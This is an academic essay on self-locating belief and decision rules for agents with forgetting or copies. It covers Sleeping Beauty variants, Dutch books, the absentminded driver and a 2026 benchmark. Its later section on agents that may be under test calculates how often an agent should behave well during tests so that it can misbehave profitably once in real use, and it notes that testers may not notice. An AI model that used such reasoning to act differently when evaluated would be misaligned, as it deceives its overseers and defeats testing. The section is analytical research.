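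Using the wrong number of colours harms neither pairing as long as the agent uses the same number throughout, but wrongly believing that the label is irrelevant harms both. Suppose red appears at 20 per cent of Heads awakenings and 40 per cent of Tails awakenings. An agent should demand 4 to 1 on seeing red and 1.5 to 1 on seeing another colour. If a causal thirder and a strict double-halfer both think the label is irrelevant, they both demand 2 to 1 every time. If they are offered 3 to 1, the bets they accept on seeing red lose an average of 10 cents per run.

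A double-halfer also can't safely ignore everything she sees. DiGiovanni discusses a case by Paul Christiano in which someone thinks a mathematical statement has a 50 per cent chance of being true and then checks it on a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the calculator shows "true", the right odds are 99 to 1. Now suppose a thousand copies of an agent each use their own calculator. At least one of them will almost certainly see "true" even if the statement is false, so the double-halfer's credence stays at about 1/2. She still bets at 99 to 1 if she counts the copies that see "true", because there are about 990 of them if the statement is true and about 10 if it is false. If she also raises her credence to 99 per cent, as a lone user would, she counts the evidence twice and bets at 9,801 to 1. If she instead counts all thousand copies whether the statement is true or false,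 she ignores the calculator's result and bets at even odds.

### Briggs's argument from stability

Briggs uses details of this kind to argue for the thirder's rule without relying on any theory of choice. A good rule for belief should give the same answer when we add irrelevant facts to the description of the agent's situation. Ordinary conditioning meets this requirement. Someone who learns from a man with a baritone voice that a coin is fair should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, whether or not the description mentions the voice.

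The halfer's rule fails this test. In Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, a friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, she can rule out one of the four combinations of coin and die, Heads with blue on Monday, because on Heads she wakes only on Monday. Only one of the three equally likely combinations left has Heads, so the halfer's credence drops to 1/3. Briggs credits Robert Stalnaker with a version that needs no friend, in which Beauty tosses her own coin ten times whenever she wakes. The chance that she wakes twice and gets the same sequence both times is below 0.0005, so the halfer can bring her credence in Heads almost exactly to 1/3 just by tossing her own coin.

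Briggs also gives a general proof that the thirder's rule is stable. The proof assumes that the probability of a given detail appearing somewhere in a world is proportional to the number of instances there. Learning that the detail has appeared then multiplies each world's probability by its number of instances, as the thirder's rule does. The assumption holds when a detail cannot appear twice in the same run, as in Technicolor Beauty, but not for the coloured labels. With two colours, red appears in half of Heads runs and three quarters of Tails runs, which is less than twice as often. The thirder's credence is still stable there, because generalized thirding uses the expected number of red awakenings, which is twice as high in Tails runs.

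Briggs's argument is about credence alone, so it assumes no link between choices. It applies to the strict double-halfer because her credence changes when she sees a label. It seems a fair objection to the halfer's rule as an account of belief, but she loses nothing by the change when she bets, because her count of linked instances falls by the same factor as her odds on Tails rise. However, any other part of the system that uses her credence gets a figure that can depend on whether somebody included a time stamp in what the agent sees.

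### Two coins

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) makes the instability harder to accept. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. They show her the first coin's result on Monday and the second's on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart. When she sees Heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

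The answer seems obviously to be 1/2, since seeing how one fair coin landed is no evidence about whether the other matches it. The thirder's rule also gives 1/2, because two of the four awakenings at which she could see Heads are in the world where both coins landed Heads. But the halfer's rule gives 1/3, because it only eliminates the world with two Tails, and the coins match in just one of the three equally likely worlds that remain. By symmetry, her credence is also 1/3 if she sees Tails.

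So she knows on Sunday that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she sees. If the researchers then tell her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2, which she can also predict. Conitzer considers this second change especially bad because she doesn't sleep or forget anything in between.

Conitzer's example concerns credence only and needs no link between choices, so the strict double-halfer has the strange credence like anyone else who follows the rule. To see what it costs her, suppose that at every awakening she can bet on the coins, winning x dollars if they match and losing 1 dollar if they differ. She wakes twice either way, so she should accept at anything better than even odds. If both coins landed Heads, two instances see Heads, while only one does in each of the two worlds where they differ. On seeing Heads, the strict double-halfer compares 2x/3 with 2/3 and accepts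 when x is above 1, as she should. If she also links her choice to instances that see Tails, she compares 2x/3 with 4/3, accepts only when x is above 2, and forgoes up to a dollar per run on average.

### When unlike instances choose alike

In two other examples of Conitzer's, the link between unlike instances leads to a loss. The simpler one has separate payoffs, and a causal thirder always finds the best policy in such cases. A three-sided coin lands Heads, Tails or Edge with equal probability. Heads brings one awakening in room 1, Tails brings one in room 2, and Edge brings one in each. At every awakening Beauty chooses Left, which pays 3 dollars on Heads or Tails, or Right, which pays 2 dollars on Edge. Always choosing Left earns an average of 2 dollars per run, and always choosing Right earns 1.33.

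When Beauty wakes in room 1, she gives Heads and Edge a credence of 1/2 each. The rooms are symmetrical, so she may take her choice as evidence of what she does in room 2. Right then seems to be worth 2 dollars (half of 4) and Left 1.50 (half of 3). She chooses Right, makes the same mistake in room 2 and loses 67 cents per run. The strict double-halfer counts only one payment of 2 dollars on Edge, so she values Right at 1 dollar and correctly chooses Left. Beauty can make this mistake without being certain of the link, as long as choosing Right in one room raises the probability of Right in the other by more than half.

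In the other example, Conitzer constructs a Dutch book. Beauty wakes on both days, and one fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can pay 20 dollars for a ticket that pays 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if the second coin lands on opposite. If she buys every ticket, she loses 2 dollars either way: on grey she gains 22 and loses 24, and on opposite she loses 20 and gains 9 twice.

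The Sunday ticket is a good buy, so the mistake must be in buying the later ones. In a white room, Beauty's credence in opposite is 2/3. A causal thirder values the ticket's payout at 22 dollars, less than its price, and refuses. An evidential agent who thinks she would do the same in a black room sees a 2/3 chance of gaining 18 dollars and a 1/3 chance of losing 24, so she accepts for an expected gain of 4 dollars. Conitzer traces the error to a biased sample. Seeing white eliminates the one world in which buying in a black room loses money, but she still counts the black-room purchases that make money. Thirders and halfers have the same credences here, so switching from one view to the other wouldn't help her.

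The strict double-halfer counts one ticket in each remaining world and values it at minus 2 dollars, so she avoids the Dutch book. Conitzer notes that the Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99 per cent sure of what she would do in the other room. In fact, it works whenever buying in one room raises the probability of buying in the other by more than a third.

Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces the two awakenings with two women who have the same psychology and share a bank account. One wakes when the original Beauty would have seen white, and the other when Beauty would have seen black. They cannot communicate, and if each assumes that the other will choose as she does, they lose the same 2 dollars between them.

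### Whether the strict rule is an honest escape

The strict rule avoids the Dutch book, but Conitzer thinks its consequences are too implausible to accept. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. Likewise, it would be odd for Beauty to treat her choice in a white room as conclusive evidence of what she does in white rooms but no evidence of what she does in black ones. We could imagine a brain scan showing that she uses separate parts of her brain for the two colours. But we could just as easily imagine one showing that colour plays no part in her decisions, and then the strict rule would require her to disregard something she knows about herself.

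This is a strong objection to strictness as a claim about evidence. It matters less to someone designing an agent, because Tewolde and colleagues define the strict rule as a way of calculating, and the agent can follow it regardless of what it would do in a black room. The risk for the designer is that an agent that can learn about itself may discover the wider link and start using it.

DiGiovanni defends evidential agents who count twice in a different way, in reply to Briggs's Dutch book against the evidential thirder. If the agent can commit herself before the run, she will commit not to take the losing combination. If she cannot, then on waking she should do what looks best given what she now believes, even if it leads to a loss judged from Sunday's point of view. But a designer chooses before the run, which is when DiGiovanni agrees that the agent should commit herself, so the defence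 does not support building in the double count.

Another solution is to keep the wide link and change the credence. Conitzer considers a halfer who treats her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings in the actual world. In the two-coin case, she was certain to see Heads if both coins landed Heads, but had only an even chance of seeing Heads if the coins landed differently. Her credence that the coins match is therefore 1/2, as it should be. With the coloured labels, her credence in Heads stays at 1/2 for any number of colours.

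Such a halfer bets correctly if she links her choice to exactly the instances in the pool she imagines she was picked from, and if they all face the same payoffs in a given world. For a world W, let N(W) be the number of instances in the pool and S(W) the number that see what she sees. Her credence in W is proportional to P(W) × S(W)/N(W). Her link multiplies the payoff by N(W), so she weights W by P(W) × S(W) when betting, as the thirder does. With two colours, for example, she demands 2 to 1 if she links her choice to both Tails instances, but would accept 1.5 to 1 if she linked it only to instances with her own label.

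She would also correctly choose Left with the three-sided coin. Conitzer prevents this by adding, on Heads and Tails, another awakening in a third room where she has nothing to choose. The pool then contains an instance that her choice isn't linked to, and she chooses wrongly again. The grey room has the same effect in the Dutch book. If she leaves grey awakenings out of the pool, her credence in opposite falls from 2/3 to 1/2, she values the ticket at minus 3 dollars and she refuses it. Conitzer mentions this reply, which draws on Nick Bostrom's idea of reference classes, and objects that her beliefs would then depend on which bets she is offered. That seems right, and it makes her credence unsuitable for anything but the bet.

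### When the link seems too weak

A double-halfer can also link her choice too weakly to instances that see exactly what she sees. Take the original puzzle without labels. If accepting the bet makes her only 0.5 more confident that she accepts it at the other Tails awakening, she counts 1.5 losses on Tails instead of 2. She then accepts offers between 1.5 and 2. At 1.80 she loses an average of 10 cents per run, and the loss can reach nearly 25 cents. With n instances on Tails and a link of strength q, she demands

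1 + (n − 1)q

where she should demand n. The causal thirder doesn't estimate q at all, since she gets the factor n from her credence.

The double-halfer goes wrong even if 0.5 accurately describes how closely the instances' choices agree. With separate payoffs, each acceptance on Tails costs a dollar whether or not another instance also accepts, so the total loss from a policy of accepting includes all of them. The double-halfer's credence leaves out the number of instances because she relies on her links to account for it, and a weak link accounts for only part of it.

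DiGiovanni gives a case of this kind, adapted from Joe Carlsmith. Ten people close their eyes. If a fair coin lands Heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands Tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can take the usual bet. You see that your jacket is red but can't see the others. If you are a double-halfer, you reason that somebody was going to see a red jacket either way, so your credence in Heads stays at 1/2. You know the others go through the same thoughts, but unconscious differences might still lead them to choose differently.

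Judged in advance, accepting the bet is worthwhile only when x is above 10. An evidential double-halfer with a link of 0.5 to each of the nine others accepts when x is above 5.5, and if everyone reasons this way, the group can lose nearly $2.25 per run on average. If she doesn't care about the others, she accepts anything better than even odds, and the group can lose nearly $4.50. A causal thirder needs odds of 10 to 1 even if she is selfish, because she gives Tails ten times the weight of Heads.

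The strict double-halfer therefore needs a link of exactly 1 to instances that see what she sees and exactly 0 to all others. A tester can measure both links by finding the lowest x at which the agent accepts the usual bet, first without labels and then with unique labels. With two instances on Tails, the threshold without labels is 1 plus the link between identical instances. With unique labels, it is 2 plus twice the link between instances that see different labels. A sound agent of either kind has a threshold of 2 in both tests. Testing at a single setting can mislead because the two errors can cancel. An agent with a link of 1/3 to every other instance, regardless of label, has the correct threshold of 2 when there are two colours, but its threshold is about 1.33 without labels and 2.67 with unique ones.

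### Links that a causal thirder has to estimate

A causal thirder can do without link strengths only when everything that depends on her choice is one of her own instances. But a predictor may be neither a copy nor a simulation of her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* distinguishes exact copies, which see what the agent sees, from "decision theoretic copies", which only act as she does. It describes looser connections with a dependence function, which takes the agent's probability for each action and returns the probability that the other party acts in the corresponding way.

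One of its examples is Newcomb's problem with 1,000 dollars in the second box and a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth 750,000 dollars on average and taking both is worth 251,000. The link has a strength of 0.5, and a causal thirder can represent it with the predictor described earlier. That predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate her, and if it doesn't, it decides at random whether to fill the box. Thirding then gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is in the simulation. Taking one box gains a million dollars if she is in the simulation and loses 1,000 if she isn't, so she values it at about 333,000 dollars more than taking both.

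Here the causal thirder, like the double-halfer, has to estimate the link's strength, but she makes the wrong choice only if her estimate is below one in a thousand.

A single number may not describe the link. In another of the paper's examples, a woman's twin behaves as if she ran three simulations of her sister, looked at what the majority did and copied it with probability 5/6. If the sister cooperates half the time, raising her probability of cooperating by one percentage point also raises the twin's by one point. If she already cooperates 90 per cent of the time, the same increase raises the twin's by only about a third of a point. An estimate of the link made at one policy can therefore be badly wrong at another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a causal agent can still accept the best policy if she adjusts her self-locating beliefs to the slope at her current policy. But if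 the other party's behaviour jumps abruptly at some point, in some cases no reasonable rule for self-locating belief will lead her to accept the best policy.

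## Payoffs that depend on what all the instances do together

Most of the bets so far paid each instance separately. When a payoff depends on what several instances do together, the proof that equally mistaken agents make equal choices no longer applies. Both pairings happened to accept the same policy in the case where a second order spoiled the first, but in other cases one pairing accepts a policy that the other rejects.

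### When only one answer counts

Suppose there is one instance on Heads and n on Tails, and each is offered the usual bet. After a Tails run, the operator picks one instance at random and settles only that instance's bet. If every instance accepts, the run wins x dollars on Heads and loses 1 dollar on Tails, so accepting is the best advance policy whenever x is above 1, for any n.

An evidential double-halfer gets this right without counting instances. She compares a Heads run that wins x with a Tails run that loses 1 and gives each a probability of 1/2. She would go wrong only if her designers had built her to multiply every Tails loss by the number of instances.

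A causal thirder uses the number of instances twice, as m in setting her credence in Tails and as k in estimating the chance, 1/k, that the operator picks her. She then gives Tails the weight m/k. If she uses the same figure for both, the weight is 1 and she chooses correctly even if the figure is wrong. But if she takes m = 4 from a recent log and k = 2 from an old manual, she demands odds of 2 to 1, refuses good offers between 1 and 2, and forgoes up to 50 cents per run. If she swaps the two figures, she accepts offers between 0.50 and 1 and loses up to 25 cents. If she has m = 4 and doesn't know that the operator settles only one bet, she can forgo nearly $1.50.

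Miscounted simulations in Newcomb's problem work the same way. Suppose the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the second box contains $1,000. If the predictor runs one simulation and trusts it, a causal thirder has credence 1/2 that she is in the simulation, and she values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both. If she wrongly believes that the predictor runs nine simulations and consults one at random, her credence that she is in a simulation rises to 9/10, but each simulation has only a 1/9 chance of being consulted. The advantage of taking one box shrinks to $99,900, so she still takes one box.

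*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves in general that two simulation models lead a causal thirder to accept the same policies if the predictor's behaviour depends on hers in the same way in both. The number of simulations is never unique, since one can always add another that the predictor ignores. This number doesn't affect which policies she accepts, because she judges a policy by how small shifts in it change its advance value, and that depends only on how the predictor responds. Miscounting doesn't harm an evidential double-halfer either, because each policy has the same advance value under both models.

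The models must agree. Suppose the second box holds $1.5 million, so that taking both boxes is best. A causal thirder who believes there are two simulations, and credits each with the whole million, compares 2/3 of $1 million with 1/3 of $1.5 million. The first is larger, so she takes one box and gets $500,000 less than she would by taking both.

### The absentminded driver

The standard example of a joint payoff comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver sitting in a bar plans her route home. Taking the second motorway exit gets her home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another.

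If she can't randomise, her best plan is never to leave, which is worth 1. Tossing a coin at each exit is better, worth 1.25 on average. If she continues with probability c at each exit, her expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at c = 2/3.

Both pairings accept this policy. A causal thirder who follows it has credence 0.6 in being at the first exit and 0.4 in being at the second. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 1.6. Leaving is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so its expected value is also 1.6. The evidential double-halfer was certain to reach an exit, so she values each c at 4c − 3c², as she did in the bar.

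Piccione and Rubinstein called the case a paradox because a driver who had planned never to leave would change her mind on the road. She would think she was equally likely to be at either exit and expect a payoff of 2 from leaving. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997), they sort the replies by whether a driver at one exit can control what she does at the next. Four of the approaches they describe give 2/3. A fifth, which they credit to Barton Lipman, assumes that she will also do later whatever she decides now. If the driver combines this assumption with the thirder's credences, the only stable policy is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.185. She then counts the second exit twice, once in her credence and once as a consequence of what she does at the first.

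Piccione and Rubinstein didn't accept that any of these approaches was the only correct one. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" convinces a driver that a change of mind is a single event, when she will soon face identical circumstances. This is a somewhat persuasive objection to causal reasoning in people. For a designer, though, the causal assumption is one half of a calculation that works when the other half is thirding, and Lipman's version shows what goes wrong when only one half is changed.

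### Miscounting the exits

Suppose now that the road has n exits and that home is always the last. Leaving early is worth 0 and driving past every exit is worth 1. To get home, the driver must continue n − 1 times and then leave, so the value of continuing with probability c is

4cⁿ⁻¹ − 3cⁿ

If she believes there are m exits, she calculates that the best c is 4(m − 1)/(3m), or 1 if m is four or more. The table gives the value of that policy on the actual road.

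| Exits she believes in | Continues with probability | One real exit | Two real exits | Three real exits | Four real exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2.000 | 1.333 | 0.889 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1.333 | 1.185 | 1.053 | 0.936 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the original road with two exits, believing there are three reduces the driver's payoff by about 0.148, while believing there is only one reduces it by the entire 1.333, to 0. Over-counting never brings the payoff below 1, because always continuing is worth 1 on every road and the over-counting driver does at least that well. But the loss from over-counting can still be large if there is only one exit, since a driver who believes there are four then gets 1 instead of 4.

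These figures assume that the driver finds the best policy for the road she believes she is on. An evidential double-halfer always finds it, because there is only one information set. A causal thirder may accept a worse policy.

### Always leaving at the first exit

Suppose a causal thirder believes the road has three exits, and her policy is always to leave. She knows she is at the first exit, because with this policy she never reaches another. If she continued just this once, she would leave at the second exit, which she believes is worth 0, the same as leaving now. Since deviating once does not seem to help, she accepts the policy. It earns 0 on the real road, which has two exits.

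The over-count creates this trap. A driver who knew there were only two exits would see that continuing once takes her home, and would abandon the policy. The evidential double-halfer who believes in three exits also abandons it, because she assigns a value of 1.053 to continuing with probability 8/9 at every exit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which the agent counts correctly. The only payoff, 6, comes from continuing twice and then leaving, and only the causal agent accepts always leaving.

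A driver who believes there are three exits is trapped only if she never continues. If she continues even 1 per cent of the time, continuing looks better to her than leaving, and small improvements will raise her probability of continuing to 8/9. But this incentive gets weaker the longer she believes the road to be. If she believes there are ten exits and continues 10 per cent of the time, the most she thinks she can gain by changing is about 0.0000003 per run. A learning program that stops when the possible gain is below 0.000001 would leave her continuing 10 per cent of the time, which earns 0.37 on the real road.

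A driver who can't randomise is worse off. A causal thirder who believes there are three exits and always continues gives each exit a credence of 1/3. Leaving then seems to be worth 4/3, more than the 1 she expects from continuing, so she rejects always continuing. The only fixed policy she accepts is always leaving, which is worth 0. The evidential double-halfer compares the two fixed policies as wholes and always continues, which earns 1. Even with the right count of two exits, a causal thirder who can't randomise accepts neither fixed policy. A designer who wants a causal thirder for problems of this kind should therefore give it a source of randomness.

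An agent who counts her copies correctly and has a random device can still be trapped. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that the driver values the journey at 4/3 in the bar but at more than that once she reaches an exit. A thirder values it at 1.6 there. Suppose someone waits at every exit and offers her 1.50 to end the journey. She should always take the offer, because 1.50 is more than 4/3. But a causal thirder who has been refusing it and continuing with probability 2/3 compares 1.50 with 1.6, so she keeps refusing and loses about 0.17 per run. If she had started with the policy of always taking the offer, she would have kept to that instead. The evidential double-halfer still values the journey at 4/3 when she reaches an exit, so she takes the offer.

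### Why the thirder accepts everything the double-halfer does

If the agents can randomise, the causal thirder accepts every policy that the double-halfer does, even when both have the same wrong model of the situation.

Suppose an evidential double-halfer accepts some policy. Then, according to her model, no change of action throughout an information set would raise the policy's advance value, even if the change shifts only a very small probability from one action to another. As in the earlier proof for the best policy, a causal thirder with the same model sees a gain in switching only if such a small shift would raise the advance value, so the thirder accepts the policy too. This argument relies only on the two agents sharing a model, so it holds even if the model has the wrong number of instances.

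The causal thirder's list of policies includes every policy on the double-halfer's, so in real earnings her worst policy is at least as bad and her best at least as good. When there are really two exits but the agents believe there are three, the causal thirder earns either 0 or 1.185, while the double-halfer earns 1.185. If there is really only one exit, a causal thirder who always leaves gets home and earns 4, while the double-halfer earns 1.333. This advantage is luck, because the thirder has no reason to think that always leaving is a good policy.

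The two pairings differ only if the agent has to find its own policy. If a designer calculates the best policy for the believed situation and installs it, both agents will keep it, and a wrong count reduces their payoffs by the same amount.

A causal thirder can even accept the worst possible policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* returns to the woman whose twin acts as if she had consulted three simulations of the woman. The sisters are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the twin, who wakes twice, counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. The woman gets 3 if both sisters cooperate, 5 if only her twin does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only she does. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.19. A causal thirder with the simulation model also accepts never cooperating, worth 2.08, and the worst policy,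 cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, worth 1.68. She accepts the worst policy because cooperating and defecting look equally good to her at exactly that rate, although the slightest change in the rate would start her moving away from it. An evidential double-halfer with the same model accepts only the best policy.

### When the double-halfer also gets stuck

The double-halfer's protection extends only to instances in the same information set. In another example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and then chooses again at a point it can distinguish from the first. Choosing left twice pays 1, choosing right twice pays 2, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent's policy is to choose left both times, changing only one choice lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Causal thirders and evidential double-halfers therefore both accept this policy,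 and would do so even if choosing right twice paid a million.

The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues suggests picturing an evidential double-halfer as a team with one member for each information set, all of whom get the same payoff. She accepts a policy if no member can improve it alone. Such a policy is the best one if the team has only one member, but a larger team can be stuck with a bad policy that it can improve only if several members change at once.

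A mistaken belief can help here. Suppose an agent wrongly thinks she can't tell her two choices apart, and so treats them as one information set. If she is an evidential double-halfer, she then considers changing both at once and accepts only the policy of always choosing right. She earns 2, while an agent with the correct model may earn only 1. A causal thirder with the same false belief still accepts always choosing left.

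### How hard each kind of policy is to find

Finding the best advance policy is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Even deciding whether any policy can reach a given value is NP-hard, and it remains so if we allow errors of up to almost an eighth of the range of payoffs.

A causal thirder's policies are much easier to find and check than an evidential double-halfer's. A causal thirder can check a policy by comparing the available actions one at a time, but an evidential double-halfer has to consider every mixture of them. In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent chooses left, centre or right, and choosing left returns it to the same choice with no memory of the first. It earns 5 if it chooses left, then right, and then makes a certain final choice. Suppose its policy is to make that final choice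 but always to choose centre, which earns nothing. Switching entirely to left or entirely to right doesn't help, but mixing the two equally earns 1.25 on average. No fast way of checking every mixture is known for the general case.

A computer can find a causal thirder's policy to moderate precision in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2024 that the same is true for an evidential double-halfer if the number of actions at each information set is limited. Without that limit, it can't be true unless NP and ZPP, two classes of problem that experts believe to be different, are the same. When the required precision is extremely high, both policies are thought to be hard to find, though the double-halfer's is probably harder.

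Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It may for large problems, but it needs less computation because it considers only small changes to the policy, which is also why it can get trapped. The way an agent searches matters more than the belief rule its designer intends. An agent meant to be an evidential double-halfer can still stop wherever a causal thirder would if it learns by making small improvements to its policy.

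### Agents that may be in a test

Joint payoffs arise whenever someone tests an agent before using it, because an agent that behaves badly in a test loses everything it could have earned later. In the simple testing example from Tewolde and colleagues (2026), the agent faces at most two tests. It earns 10 for behaving badly in real use, 1 for behaving well there, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test.

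If each test again has a 4/5 chance, an agent that behaves well with probability g earns, on average,

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

The first factor is the chance that the agent is put into use, and the second is what it earns once in use. The best g is about 0.55, which yields 2.43.

The table shows what happens if the agent is wrong about the maximum number of tests, which is actually two. The last column is for an agent that learns by small improvements within its own model, and gives the starting values of g from which it ends up never behaving well.

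| Most tests it expects | Best g by its own model | True value | Starting values that lead to never behaving well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | all |
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.37 | none |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.43 | below 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.43 | below 0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | all |

Expecting one test too many barely lowers the agent's payoff if it finds the best policy for its model. Expecting two too many lowers the payoff by 0.43, as much as expecting none. An agent that expects up to four tests considers it hopeless to pass them all and still misbehave afterwards, so it always misbehaves and relies on the one-in-five chance that nobody tests it. Evidential double-halfers are as prone to this mistake as causal thirders.

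The pairings differ when the agent expects two or three tests, because the causal thirder then also accepts never behaving well. When she correctly expects two, she values misbehaving at 2 and a single good act at only 1.8, since she expects to misbehave at the next decision anyway. Over-counting makes this outcome more likely. If every starting value is equally likely, about 2 per cent of learners end up never behaving well when they expect up to two tests, and about 17 per cent do when they expect up to three.

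The tester may not notice much difference between an agent that follows the best policy and one that never behaves well. The chance that a run ends with the agent misbehaving in real use is about 22 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second.

### The 2026 benchmark

Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 paper contains the first benchmark for decision problems with forgetting. Of its 61 problems, 20 extend the testing example to several scenarios and several rounds of real use, so an agent may behave well in one scenario to reach another where misbehaving pays more. Another 23 ask the agent to find hidden groups in a network while forgetting every unsuitable candidate it has examined. The other 18 are random decision trees. The largest problem has about 23 million decision points and outcomes.

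The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds the best advance policy if it finishes, with methods that improve a policy step by step. These methods stop when no single act seems to offer a gain of more than a millionth, so they search for policies that a causal thirder accepts. They include several forms of gradient descent and of regret matching, which favours actions that would have earned more in earlier rounds.

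Gurobi finished 17 of the 61 problems within the time limit, which was four hours for most of them. Eight of the 17 were testing problems, and on these every step-by-step method also reached the best value. On one of the eight, which had about 34,000 points, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes and regret matching took less than three seconds. On each of the 12 testing problems that Gurobi couldn't finish, the step-by-step methods all reached the same value. On one of these, that value was 8.54, while the best policy Gurobi had found when time ran out was worth 6.41.

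This is encouraging for causal thirders in tests, but it doesn't rule out traps. The researchers started each method from 12 random policies and reported the median result. A trap that catches 2 per cent of starting points, as in the simple example with the correct number of tests, would hardly ever change the median.

On the random problems, the causal policies were sometimes clearly worse. In one problem with about 7,000 points, the best value is 0.53, and the step-by-step methods reached 0.49 or 0.50. In another with about 42,000 points, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before time ran out, while the other methods reached between 0.55 and 0.65.

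The losses can be far larger in problems constructed to produce them. In one family of examples from the paper's appendix, the agent chooses the probability x of an action, and its policy is worth (xᵏ − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, the value is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1, but it falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.89. A step-by-step method that starts anywhere in that range moves down to x = 0 and stays there, so about 89 per cent of random starts end at a value of 0.1. There is only one information set, so an evidential double-halfer accepts only x = 1. Increasing k, which means repeating the choice more times within a run, widens the range of starts that lead to x = 0.

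The benchmark doesn't measure how much a miscount lowers the payoff, because every method works with the true decision tree. But the code is public, so a tester could run a method on a tree with the wrong number of simulations and then score the resulting policy on the correct tree.

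## Choosing a count and a pairing under uncertainty

An agent can be unsure how many instances of it exist without being wrong about anything. With separate payoffs, this uncertainty causes no loss as long as the agent's probabilities for the possible counts are accurate.

### Averaging over the possible counts

Suppose Tails brings two instances half the time and four the other half, and every instance can take the usual bet at odds of x to 1. The uncertainty splits Tails into two worlds with a probability of 1/4 each, so always accepting is worth

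x/2 − 2/4 − 4/4 = (x − 3)/2

dollars per run. The agent should accept when x is above 3, which is the average count on Tails. A causal thirder has credence 1/4 in Heads, 1/4 in the two-instance world and 1/2 in the four-instance world, so she compares x/4 with 3/4. An evidential double-halfer compares x/2 with 2/4 + 4/4. Both accept above 3.

An agent that knew in advance how many instances Tails would bring could do better. At x = 2.50, it would accept when the number was two and refuse when it was four, earning an average of 12.5 cents more per run. That difference is the value of the information, but it isn't a loss in the sense used so far, because no policy available to the uncertain agent earns it.

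The agent is wrong when its probabilities don't match how often each count occurs. If Tails always results in four instances, the agent wrongly accepts offers between 3 and 4 and loses up to 50 cents per run. An agent that assumed two instances would lose up to a dollar.

The average here is the mean, not the median or the most likely count. If stakes vary with the count, the agent must average the total amount at stake across the possible counts. Suppose Tails is equally likely to produce one instance that stands to lose 1 dollar or nine that each stand to lose a third of a dollar, and the agent can't see the stake. The average total is 2 dollars, whereas multiplying the average count by the average stake would give 3.33 dollars.

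When payoffs are joint, planning for the average count can give the wrong policy. Suppose the absentminded driver's road is equally likely to have one exit or three, with home always at the last. If she plans for two exits, she continues with probability 2/3 and earns an average of 1.44. Always leaving earns 4 on the short road and 0 on the long one, an average of 2, which is the best she can do. Both pairings lead to this policy if their decision tree contains both roads.

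### A one per cent chance of a thousand instances

An unlikely possibility can dominate an average. Suppose Tails produces one instance with probability 99 per cent and a thousand with probability 1 per cent, for an average of 10.99. Each instance can buy a ticket that pays 1 dollar on Heads. An agent with either pairing will pay at most 1/(1 + 10.99) dollars, or about 8.3 cents, per ticket. If Tails always produced one instance, the agent would pay up to 50 cents.

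The causal thirder and the evidential double-halfer arrive at the same price from different beliefs. The thirder assigns a probability of 83 per cent to being in a thousand-instance run, while the double-halfer assigns it 0.5 per cent.

| Chance of a thousand instances on Tails | Average count on Tails | Highest price for the ticket | Causal thirder's credence in a thousand-instance run | Evidential double-halfer's credence |
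|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.10 | 47.6 cents | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 33.3 cents | 33.3% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10.99 | 8.3 cents | 83.4% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100.90 | 1.0 cent | 98.1% | 5% |

An agent that goes by the most likely count will buy the ticket at 49 cents. In ordinary runs it gains about a cent on average, but one run in 200 has a thousand instances and costs it $490, so overall it loses an average of about $2.44 per run. A tester has an even chance of seeing no such run among the first 138, so a short test record is weak evidence of how often they occur. That estimate has to come mostly from knowing what could start a thousand copies.

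Taking an unfounded possibility seriously is also costly. If Tails always produces one instance, an agent that allows for the possibility of a thousand refuses good tickets priced between 8.3 and 50 cents and forgoes up to 42 cents per run.

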